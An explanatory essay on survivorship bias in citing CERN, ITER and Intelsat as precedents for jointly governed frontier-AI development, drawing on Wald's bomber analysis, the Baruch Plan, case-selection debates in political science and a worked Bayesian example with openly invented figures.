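# Survivorship bias in citing CERN, ITER and Intelsat as models for governing frontier AI

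## What are CERN, ITER and Intelsat, and what is survivorship bias?

CERN, ITER and Intelsat are organisations through which several governments have jointly funded, owned and run the development of a technology. CERN does particle physics, ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor, and Intelsat set up the first worldwide system of communications satellites. People who want governments to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) jointly often cite the three as proof that it can be done. Critics reply that these were the easy cases. They argue that governments were able to share a particle collider because none expected to lose a war without one, and that this is poor evidence of whether they would share a technology on which they may think their survival depends. These critics accuse the advocates of survivorship bias, which means drawing a conclusion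 from the cases that succeeded or lasted without taking account of the failures.

### The three ventures

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva. European states set it up in 1954, under UNESCO's auspices, after Niels Bohr and other physicists had lobbied for a shared laboratory to help rebuild European science. The member states fund it with public money, and each has one vote on its council. Chatham House, a London policy institute that has considered CERN as a model for AI, counted 23 members, 22 of them European plus Israel; Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. The members share equipment that none of them could afford alone, above all the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build over a decade. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The World Wide Web was also invented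 at CERN, although that kind of work was not why the laboratory was founded. The collider was scheduled to stop in mid-2026 for an upgrade and restart around 2030.

ITER is a reactor under construction in the south of France that has not yet run. It is meant to show that fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, can work as a source of energy. The machine is designed to heat a thin gas of hydrogen to about 150 million degrees, hold it in place with magnets, and produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. That is a ratio of 10, and the record for a magnetic fusion machine is 0.67, according to ITER's *FAQs*. ITER will not generate electricity. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and the agreement between them took effect in October 2007. According to ITER, Europe covers 45.6 percent of the construction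 cost and the other six cover 9.1 percent each, nearly all of it in finished parts and buildings instead of cash, so every member's industry gets practice in making the components of a fusion plant.

The project is very late. Its first plan scheduled plasma for 2018, and in 2016 the ITER Council, on which the members sit, moved that to 2025. The current plan, from June 2024, has fusion research starting in 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026). The move from 2025 to 2035 overstates the latest delay, because the old plan began with a brief low-power run followed by years of further assembly, while the new one begins with a more complete machine. The most important runs, which use deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the tenfold gain, have moved from 2035 to 2039.

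In 2001 the planners expected ITER's construction to cost €5 billion. There is no meaningful single total today, because each member makes its parts at home, in its own currency and at its own prices. But the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, reports that the agency responsible for Europe's share now expects that share alone to cost €25.8 billion, up from €21.6 billion a year earlier in the same prices. According to ITER's own pages, the Council approved the 2024 plan. The auditors, citing the Council's decisions, found that it took note of the plan and endorsed it for working use but never formally approved it. The new plan runs to 2059, but the ITER Agreement ends in 2042. The Council can extend the agreement by ten years, which would still leave the plan's last seven years without a legal basis.

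The members are carrying out the plan anyway, as Fusion for Energy's *F4E 2025 Final Accounts* (2026) confirm for the European side, and they are doing fairly well against this later timetable. In November 2025 the Council heard that work was somewhat ahead of schedule and under its planned spending, according to ITER (2025). By July 2026 the builders had installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main segments, almost six months early, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported. All seven members, including the United States and, despite the EU's sanctions, Russia, sent representatives to the Council's meeting in June 2026, according to ITER (2026). Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes fusion as the exception to the break, and a dilemma for Brussels, which still relies on Russian expertise and technology for the project. CERN suspended Russia's observer status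 in March 2022, but an observer is easier to exclude than a member that is making parts of the reactor.

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a commercial venture from the start. The research organisation Forethought recounts its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which argues for using it as a model for AI. The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a system alone. But it wanted a quick success in the space race, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to gain a monopoly that served only rich countries. In August 1964 the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own a global system together. Members put in capital and paid for the service they used, and in return received a share of the profits and access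 to the technology. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to carry the moon landing. Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellite systems and to fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War removed much of the United States' reason for supporting it, and in 2001 the member states privatised it. A small intergovernmental body remained to oversee its public-service duties, but the satellites went to a company, which the Luxembourg operator SES has owned since July 2025.

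### Wald and the missing aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a Hungarian-born mathematician, worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which did calculations for the American military. In the popular story, officers show Wald where bullets have struck the bombers that came back. The holes cluster on the wings and fuselage, so the officers propose armouring those areas. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, which have hardly any holes because the bombers hit there did not come back.

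In 1943 Wald wrote eight memoranda under the title *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. They address how to estimate the likelihood that a hit will bring a plane down when nobody can inspect the planes that went down. They contain algebra and worked examples with invented numbers, and they don't describe a meeting with officers. The well-known drawing of a bomber covered in red dots is a modern illustration and doesn't show wartime data.

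One of the examples shows how this is possible. Suppose 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Looking only at the returned planes, one would conclude that hits are harmless, since they took 102 hits between them and every one of them landed. Wald instead assumed that enemy fire accounted for all 20 losses, and that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit it takes. A plane that takes two hits then survives with probability q², so if 20 planes came back with two hits, about 20/q² must have been hit twice in all. The same goes for the other groups. Added up, they have to equal the 80 planes that did not come home untouched:

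32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit has roughly a 15 percent chance of destroying the plane. Wald extended the method to different parts of the aircraft by comparing each part's share of the hits on returning planes with the share expected from its exposure. If a part has fewer holes than expected, hits there tend to be fatal. So the inference in the popular story is sound and follows from his work, even if the conversation is an embellishment.

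The correction depends on knowing how many planes took off. Without the figure of 400, the equation has no right-hand side. Anyone who argues from CERN, ITER and Intelsat lacks an equivalent total, because there is no agreed list of all the occasions on which states tried to develop a technology together, or considered it and gave up.

What counts as survival is also less clear for organisations than for bombers. CERN is the clearest case, since it has done what its founders wanted and is still doing it. ITER has survived, as its members still meet and deliver parts despite a war and several budget revisions, but its main scientific result cannot arrive before 2039, so for now it can be cited only as a success in cooperation. Intelsat would fail a test of survival, because it stopped being an intergovernmental venture in 2001, although it reached its first goal within five years and kept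 a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. An advocate who says that all three "worked" is therefore making a different claim about each. The claim about ITER is the weakest, at least for anyone who wants the joint project to produce a working technology on time.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan is the failed attempt that most influences this debate. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onward, and license and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was running. The commission endorsed the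 plan at the end of that year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. CERN and Intelsat appeal to people who hope for joint development of AI partly because they offer an alternative precedent to cite.

### Decisive and important technologies

The critics' explanation for why the Baruch Plan failed and CERN succeeded rests on a distinction between strategically decisive and strategically important technologies. A technology is *strategically decisive* if a state that alone possessed it could dominate its rivals or force them to yield. It is *strategically important* if it affects a state's prestige, influence or security without deciding the balance of power. The two are easy to confuse because governments often describe the projects they fund as strategic.

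Communications satellites were important in this sense. Forethought calls them "strategically important" with good reason, because American officials expected a global system to win them influence in developing countries, and military planners valued links that might survive a nuclear strike on the ground. If the Soviet Union had built a global system first, the United States would have been embarrassed and lost some influence over what people in non-aligned countries watched and heard, but it would not have had to surrender anything. Satellites were also dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes, but a technology can be dual-use without being close to decisive, as lorries are.

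The atomic bomb is the usual example of a decisive technology, but even there the label needs some care. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, in part because it had few of them at first. Whether states cooperate, though, probably depends more on what they believe at the time than on what historians conclude later. In 1946 neither government could know how much a monopoly on the bomb would matter, so each had to negotiate as if it might be decisive.

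The same uncertainty surrounds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought concedes that AGI's military uses will matter more than those of satellites did. But a technology can be far more useful to armies than satellites and still leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, so this alone does not put AGI in the same class as nuclear weapons. The critics' argument depends on the stronger claim that governments will believe whoever alone has advanced AI can dominate the rest.

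## Which AI proposals cite these organisations, and why these ones?

People cite CERN, ITER and Intelsat in debates about AI for different purposes, and the charge of survivorship bias applies to some of these more than others. Some writers want a *design template* they can copy, such as CERN's shared equipment. Others offer the ventures as *evidence of feasibility*, arguing that governments managed this once and so could manage it again. Others use the names as *rhetoric*, because a plan associated with CERN sounds more respectable than an unfamiliar one.

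Survivorship bias most weakens the argument that an international AI project is feasible because organisations like CERN exist. That argument is about the odds of success, so it needs a list of failed attempts, which is missing. The failures matter less to a proposal that copies CERN's voting rules, since the main question is whether the rules suit an AI laboratory. They still matter a little, because if several collapsed projects used the same rules, the rules probably aren't what made CERN work.

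### Proposals for a global project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched four international bodies for AI. Its eleven co-authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. One of these bodies, the AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse, and would give them engineers, access to companies' models and a great deal of computing power. The Project "would be modeled after large-scale scientific collaborations like ITER and CERN".

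Ho and colleagues use CERN and ITER as a loose template for the Project. They want similar scale, pooled equipment and the international standing that attracts good people. They also like CERN's approach to intellectual property, and suggest that the Project publish its safety findings while members share or cheaply license anything of commercial value. But they add that the Project need not be intergovernmental, since much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. The Project would not build frontier AI, so the line about ITER and CERN is not an argument for building AGI jointly. Ho and colleagues treat building frontier AI as a possible task for another of the four bodies, the Frontier AI Collaborative, for which they cite different precedents. These include Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and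 the Atomic Development Authority, which the Baruch Plan would have created.

The military problem does come back in another form, though, because safety researchers need to work with advanced models, and people with access to a model may be able to copy it. Visiting physicists pose no such risk to CERN's collider. To reduce the risk, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and giving researchers only the access their work requires. Some tests only require sending a model questions. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Project would be the best way to pursue safety research.

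Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed something much more drastic in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation (the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations) and make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. They would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Researchers in one heavily guarded facility would first try to match existing models using safer designs, and only then make those designs more capable. All members would share the benefits.

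In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER in support of MAGIC's monopoly. They write that large collaborations keep control of a technology by concentrating it in one place. CERN "retains exclusive access" to its facilities, they say, and no single country could replicate ITER because of the cost and complexity. These examples don't fit MAGIC very well. CERN has the only machine of its kind because nobody else has paid for one, and no treaty forbids a rival collider. Unlike CERN and ITER, MAGIC would need a ban to keep its monopoly, and its members would have to enforce that ban against companies and states that could afford to build advanced AI and might badly want to.

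However, the proposal doesn't make the error that critics have in mind, which is inferring from CERN that states would agree to a moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues state that they "do not address the political feasibility" of one. They describe an institution that might be desirable but don't explain why the United States and China would accept it.

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how governments could use their influence over AI chips. One option they discuss is a joint AI megaproject, in which several states would pool expensive chips for a single effort, much as CERN's members share accelerators. Sastry and colleagues suggest exploring this option, but don't predict that states will agree to it.

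Haydn Belfield, one of their co-authors, has also proposed pairing such a project with a regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, an International AI Agency would check that countries were using compute safely, and only countries that accepted its checks could import large numbers of advanced chips. A "CERN for AI" would centralise the training of frontier models. Belfield therefore uses CERN as the model for the shared laboratory and nuclear inspections as the model for enforcement. This division is sensible, because CERN is no guide to stopping an unwilling state from building something.

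Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea his main proposal in late 2024. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he argued for merging the leading AI efforts "into a single highly secure, safe, and transparent project", which he called a "civilian AI development effort". He wasn't sure about keeping the CERN name and mentioned Intelsat and ITER as other possible analogies, so his case presumably doesn't depend on CERN's record. He wanted people to examine the idea more seriously than they had.

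A merger is also harder than founding CERN, which added a laboratory to the ones its founding countries already had and didn't require anyone to hand over a business. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay posted in 2026 on the online forum LessWrong, argues that merging the existing companies would be much harder than creating a new institution, and that even the French developer Mistral, which is well behind the leaders, would resist. Intelsat is a closer parallel because it required the United States to share a lead. The case for using Intelsat as a model rests mainly on Forethought's report, by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill.

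### The European version and the Commission's use of the label

The European campaign is older than any of these papers. Rüland, in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, traces it to 2017, when a group of researchers began calling for a "CERN for AI". They wanted a publicly funded centre, supported by a network of other sites, to end the fragmentation of European research and help Europe catch up with the United States and China. In 2018 they founded an association, CLAIRE (now CAIRNE), to promote the idea. It lobbied members of the European Parliament, wrote for newspapers and held events, and over the following years the idea spread from specialists to the head of the European Commission.

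In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. That September the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, published a detailed plan. *CERN for AI* proposes that Europe spend €30 to 35 billion over three years on compute for an institution whose main task would be to make AI trustworthy.

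An op-ed from the following month, the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, makes the feasibility argument explicitly. It says Europe needs large cross-border investments to compete, and then: "Fortunately, there is a precedent: the CERN nuclear research centre." CERN is quite good evidence that European countries can fund expensive science together. They are allies, they have done it for seventy years, and a wish to keep up with the United States and China gives them a reason to do it again. The precedent is weaker on the amount, because CERN runs on somewhat more than a billion euros a year and this plan would need ten billion or more.

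In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert retold CERN's early history to encourage people to build an AI equivalent, but he concluded that CERN was "an outlier in diplomatic success". By his reckoning, nearly four and a half years passed between the December 1949 speech that proposed a shared laboratory and full ratification of the treaty. People can still learn from how an outlier came about, but they shouldn't expect the next attempt to go as well.

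The Centre's fuller blueprint relies much less on CERN than its title suggests. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) write that the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste". They want programme managers to have a lot of freedom, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency whose projects included the forerunner of the internet. The institution would be an EU Joint Undertaking, an existing type of partnership under EU law, with different tiers of membership. The CERN name is therefore partly rhetoric, although the aim of pooling money and people in one institution does come from CERN.

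The Commission has used the label even more loosely. According to the European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, von der Leyen announced funding in February 2025 for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models, and called the scheme a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American.

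The label has also been applied to RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to give scientists better access to AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned in *The RAISE trilemma* that without more focus it could become "everything and nothing at once". By October 2026 the Commission was collecting pledges of models, computing capacity, software and data for RAISE. The first contributors included Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donated resources may be useful to scientists, but they are very different from a laboratory that governments own and fund.

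CAIRNE's leaders think the Commission has taken their idea and emptied it. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, name six features that they believe made CERN succeed:

- a treaty between governments
- independence from industry, from single countries and from the Commission, with public money only
- a council on which each member has a scientific and a political delegate
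- large and stable funding over decades
- concentration of people and equipment in one place
- the movement of scientists between CERN and their home institutions

The gigafactories lack several of these six features, since they mix public and private money and would stand in different parts of Europe. Hoos and Irgens analyse CERN as a template in much more detail than anyone else in this debate. But they also call it "a proven blueprint for ambitious scientific collaboration", which a list of features can't establish, because they chose the six by looking at a success. Finding out which features mattered would require checking whether laboratories that struggled also had them, and whether others did well without them.

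Meanwhile, several governments have moved towards building frontier models together. In February 2026 the European Commission launched a competition to fund a single project to train one (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). France, Germany and the Commission had also been planning a joint laboratory since November 2025, which Bertuzzi expected to launch in late March (*Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, 2026). The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seems to have grown out of that plan, launched on 2 December. Its members are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

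EFAI is the nearest thing so far to a joint venture in frontier AI. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The funding is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for, although more could follow. EFAI's founders are close allies, and none of them is home to one of the leading AI companies. If it succeeds, it will show that countries that are behind can combine to catch up, but it will be weak evidence of whether countries in the lead would share. Meanwhile, a self-described co-author of a CERN for AI paper wrote in a 2026 comment on the blog Silicon Continent that they had moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier.

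The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that call themselves a "CERN for AI", and found that they use the name for very different things. The essayist who wrote *A CERN for AI is a distraction* summarised the results in a comment drafted with the AI model Claude, which lists four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to secure enough compute for Europe to compete, and a joint project to build frontier models. In the same comment, the essayist says that almost nobody openly argues for the version they would favour, in which the existing companies pause and merge their work.

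Because the proposals mean different things, the survivorship criticism doesn't apply equally to all 17 entries in the catalogue. It is strongest against plans for rivals to build frontier AI jointly, and not every entry is a plan of that kind. Testing models together doesn't require any state to give up an advantage, and buying chips together requires only the buyers to do so. In a 2023 student project, *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, Wright had already complained that it was often unclear whether a proposal was meant to make AI safer or more capable. Wright also worried that the parallel with CERN could give people a "false sense" that they knew how to set up such an organisation.

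### Did the writers choose these cases because they were civilian?

None of these writers say they picked a venture because its military stakes were low. The most common reason is cost. According to Rüland, CAIRNE's founders argued that no single EU country could afford the necessary funding, and Chatham House likewise points to projects too large for one country. Chatham House also values CERN as a way of cooperating for the common good with less political interference. Hoos and Irgens think a treaty gives an institution legitimacy. Intelsat appeals partly for commercial reasons, since the members of an AGI project would also expect a return. Brundage's word "civilian" comes closest to suggesting a choice based on low military stakes, but it describes the AI project he wants, and he doesn't give it as his reason for choosing CERN.

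Several of the same people also raise security or cite military examples unprompted. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations said in the centre's *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) that a CERN for AI would help Europe "safeguard its security and geopolitical standing", and the plan it announced mentions cyberwarfare. Ho and colleagues refer readers to an earlier call for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" when they introduce their safety laboratory. In the MAGIC paper, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the original Manhattan Project as proof that a huge workforce can keep a secret. The project did keep its secret from the American public, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, so the paper presents this military case too favourably. The Manhattan Project was also a wartime effort among allies, which makes it no better than CERN as a guide to whether rivals will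 share.

Fame is a simpler explanation for the choice of CERN. According to CLAIRE's website, its founders wanted the network to achieve "brand recognition" similar to CERN's. Several people in the field told Rüland in interviews that the CERN "brand" was in principle a good way to promote a large research centre. Others thought it "misleading", because AI research doesn't need its computers in one place and because the politics of the 1950s were so different. These critics included members of ELLIS, a rival network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Biologists had once promoted that laboratory under a French name that echoed CERN's and meant "European council for biological research". People were borrowing CERN's reputation for other sciences long before AI became a concern, which suggests that its usefulness as a brand has little to do with AI's military importance.

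Fame explains the choice of ITER and Intelsat less well. ITER is probably best known for its delays, and few people outside the satellite business remember Intelsat. ITER may appeal because its members include the United States, China and Russia. The same examples also recur partly because the field is small. Brundage co-authored the 2023 paper with Ho and the 2024 paper with Sastry before writing his own proposal, so three of the texts that people cite for a CERN-like project share an author and shouldn't count as independent judgements that CERN was the best comparison.

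Another reason for citing these organisations is the wish for something to build. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* says that "Let's build together!" is "sexier" than telling people they need a ban. A campaigner who wants governments to cooperate will find it easier to point to a laboratory that discovered a particle than to a treaty that forbade something. The essay itself argues for red lines and an inspectorate like the IAEA. Some proposals combine building with a ban, as MAGIC would. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also connected the two at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause in building larger models if every other company agreed, he said "I think so", and went on to describe his old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

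All of these explanations are plausible, and the texts don't show which is right. Motives are hard to establish because writers rarely list the precedents they considered and rejected. If someone had studied a dozen joint ventures, dropped the ones with military uses and kept CERN, a reader could learn this from their notes but not from the published proposal, which would contain only the examples they kept.

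The statistical criticism doesn't depend on the writer's motive. If governments find it easier to share technologies with low military stakes, ventures in those technologies will tend to last longer and produce more, and some will become famous. A writer looking for a well-known example of cooperation will then end up with one of them, even without considering military stakes. Likewise, nobody at Wald's airfields decided to leave the lost bombers out of the sample. An advocate who chose CERN only because everyone has heard of it can therefore still be arguing from a distorted set of cases. The argument would be stronger if the advocate showed that military stakes made little difference to whether ventures succeeded, or looked for cases where the stakes were high.

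Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering early attempts at control, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She found that they often offer warnings about what is unlikely to work, as well as ideas to copy. Some examine why the Baruch Plan failed. One study attributes the Soviet refusal to a belief that the plan would lock in American dominance, and warns that an AI proposal that does the same will look unfair to rivals. Another compares successes and failures in nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals, and finds that sharing complex technology required a good deal of trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the nuclear inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as two of its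 models, and limits joint work to a partnership among American allies.

Hatz's review included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory, so it can't show how many proposals for a CERN for AI ignore nuclear cases. It does show that the failures are known in the field. Ho and colleagues knew about them too, since their paper cites a history of the Baruch Plan that Allan Dafoe, one of its eleven co-authors, had earlier written with Waqar Zaidi. The survivorship charge has more force against Hoos and Irgens's "proven blueprint" and the Centre for Future Generations' "precedent", where CERN's success is the reason to expect another. Even there, the cooperation in question is mostly among European allies, who have less to fear from one another than the US and China do.

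## How does the survivorship argument work?

Critics who object to citing CERN, ITER and Intelsat rely on three premises, though they seldom set them out:

1. Advocates picked these ventures from among the joint ventures that succeeded.
2. Low military stakes helped the ventures to succeed.
3. Frontier AI has high military stakes.

From these the critics conclude that the ventures are weak evidence about whether states would develop frontier AI together.

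The conclusion that the comparison is weak doesn't depend on the premise that advocates picked their examples from successful projects. If they had picked examples without looking at the outcomes, they would know roughly how often civilian ventures succeed. But if those successes are explained by low stakes and AI has high stakes, that success rate still describes a different kind of project, so the comparison remains weak.

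The survivorship argument depends heavily on the claim that low military stakes helped CERN, ITER and Intelsat work. If military stakes make no difference, a particle laboratory and an AI laboratory face similar odds, other things being equal. Critics can then object only that nobody has counted the failed projects, and advocates could answer by counting them. The same is true if frontier AI turns out to have low military stakes, because it then belongs in the same group as CERN and the others, whatever made them work.

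Governments shared communications satellites even though the satellites had military uses. So when critics call AI's stakes "high", they have to mean that the stakes exceed those of satellites by enough to change how governments behave.

### Missing failures, confounding and extrapolation

People who talk about survivorship bias here often mean several faults at once. The following example separates them, using invented figures because nobody has a real list of attempted ventures. Suppose states had attempted 40 joint ventures, 20 in technologies with low military stakes and 20 in technologies that governments believed to be strategically decisive.

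| Invented figures | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 low-stakes ventures | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 20 decisive-technology ventures | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| All 40 | 13 | 27 | 32.5% |

A reader who hears only about the 13 successes might infer that joint ventures generally work. If this reader picks three of the 13 at random to cite in a policy paper, the probability that all three are low-stakes ventures is 12/13 × 11/12 × 10/11, or about 77 percent.

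Leaving out the failures is the same error that Wald corrected for in his analysis of bombers. Adding the 27 failures lowers the success rate from 100 percent to about a third. This error would matter even if every venture had the same military stakes.

Counting the failures still leaves a *confounder*, a third factor that could explain both why a venture succeeded and why people cite it. In the example, that factor is low military stakes. Someone who knew all 40 outcomes but nothing about the stakes would tell governments planning a joint AI project that their chance of success was about one in three. If AI is militarily decisive, their chance based on the table is one in twenty. Comparing ventures with similar stakes corrects for this.

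*Extrapolation* beyond the observed range is a different problem. If states had never tried to share a decisive technology, the table would have no row for such technologies. The reader would then have a complete record of 20 low-stakes ventures, failures included, and 60 percent would be the correct rate for them. But the record would contain no information about what happens when the stakes rise. To draw conclusions about AI from it, the reader would need a theory of how military stakes affect cooperation.

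Some critics object that the chosen examples leave out failures, while others object that AI is too unlike a collider for any number of colliders to be informative. An advocate can answer the first objection by finding the civilian laboratories that collapsed and showing that they were few, but this doesn't address the second.

Failed ventures may also be more likely to go missing from the record when the military stakes were high. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to make, then enforce the one they chose. When states expect a deal to last, they are less tempted to cheat, because they would lose more future cooperation, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. A venture that would settle who controls a powerful technology for decades is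 therefore likely to stall during bargaining. Such failures leave behind no organisation or half-built reactor, so historians may overlook them. If high-stakes ventures tend to fail in this way, the failures missing from the record are disproportionately the ones most relevant to AI.

### What can anyone learn from successes alone?

Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, criticised her fellow political scientists for selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they turned out a certain way. In one of her examples, scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that their governments all kept organised labour weak. Many concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow.

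Geddes tested this on a much larger group of developing countries. She scored each from 1 to 4 on how far it repressed labour, using the US State Department's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the larger group it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew very slightly slower. The earlier scholars hadn't looked at the slow-growing countries, which had repressed labour about as often as the fast-growing ones.

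This is a problem for anyone who studies CERN to find out what makes a laboratory succeed, as Hoos and Irgens did with their six features. It is equally a problem for the critics. Someone who concludes that CERN, ITER and Intelsat worked because all three had low military stakes is reasoning like the scholars who credited labour repression. Plenty of failed ventures may also have had low stakes. To show that stakes mattered, critics need to look at failures and at high-stakes ventures, or at least give a good reason why stakes should matter.

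Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, replied that Geddes and others had taken a sound warning too far. They agreed that comparing successes with failures is usually better, but thought that studies of successes alone have legitimate uses. One is elimination, because a single venture that succeeded without some feature shows that the feature isn't necessary for success. CERN, for example, shows that governments can share an expensive laboratory without one of them dominating it. Similarly, one successful venture between rivals in a decisive technology would refute the claim that such a venture is impossible. Close study of successes can also suggest new explanations, which researchers can then test on other cases. And it can support counterfactual reasoning, such as asking whether CERN's members would have stayed if its experiments had begun to produce weapons.

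Collier and Mahoney also objected to some of Geddes's own tests. She had tested Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution, in which foreign military threats set off the crisis, on nine Latin American countries. Skocpol had built the theory mainly on France, Russia and China. Geddes found seven cases in which a country lost a war and had no revolution within twenty years. Collier and Mahoney pointed out that Skocpol had explicitly limited the theory to states without a colonial past. The Latin American cases might therefore have had different causes, in which case they didn't count against her theory. They also doubted the labour result. After correcting what they saw as omissions and misclassifications, they expected a positive correlation to reappear among the more developed countries.

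A longer list of cases isn't automatically better, and someone has to decide which cases belong on it. An advocate of a shared AI laboratory could object to including the Baruch Plan, because its failure may reflect the lopsided terms it offered the Soviet Union more than anything about joint development. Critics who use it as their main example of failure have to explain why it is comparable to such a laboratory.

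Collier and Mahoney also help the critics by pointing out that looking only at high outcomes tends to make a real cause seem weaker than it is. In their hypothetical set of regional governments, performance rose 0.77 points with each one-point rise in civic engagement, but only 0.18 points among governments that scored at least 120 out of 200 for performance. The figure is lower because a government with little civic engagement can reach the top group only if something else raises its performance.

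The same thing would happen with the 13 successes in the invented table. The lone success in a decisive technology probably had unusual help, such as a common enemy or a partner willing to pay for everything. It might look as sturdy as the 12 low-stakes successes, and a reader who compared only these 13 could conclude that military stakes hardly matter. Collier and Mahoney add that studying the successful cases in more depth doesn't remove this bias. A better history of CERN would help explain CERN, but it wouldn't show how often high stakes prevent cooperation.

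### How far should three successes move the odds?

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put a number on how weak the evidence is. In one form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it should not change anyone's mind.

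This example uses two invented hypotheses about joint ventures in decisive technologies: either they are workable and half succeed, or they are nearly hopeless and 5 percent succeed, as in the table. A reader who initially gives the workable hypothesis a 10 percent chance learns that three low-stakes ventures succeeded. If low-stakes ventures succeed 60 percent of the time under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 0.6³/0.6³, or 1, so the reader should stay at 10 percent.

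That is probably too strict. In a world where governments can share decisive technologies, they may trust each other more in general, and low-stakes ventures would then do better too. If those ventures succeed 70 percent of the time in that world and 60 percent in the other, the likelihood ratio becomes (0.7/0.6)³, or about 1.59, and the reader's probability for that world should rise from 10 percent to 15. Averaged over both hypotheses, the chance that any particular venture in a decisive technology succeeds rises from 9.5 percent to about 12.

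Even this small change assumes that the reader came across three ventures at random and all three had succeeded, whereas advocates look for successes to cite. If an advocate searched through 20 low-stakes ventures, the probability of finding at least three successes would be above 99.999 percent under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio would then return to almost exactly 1, because the advocate could cite three successes whichever hypothesis was true.

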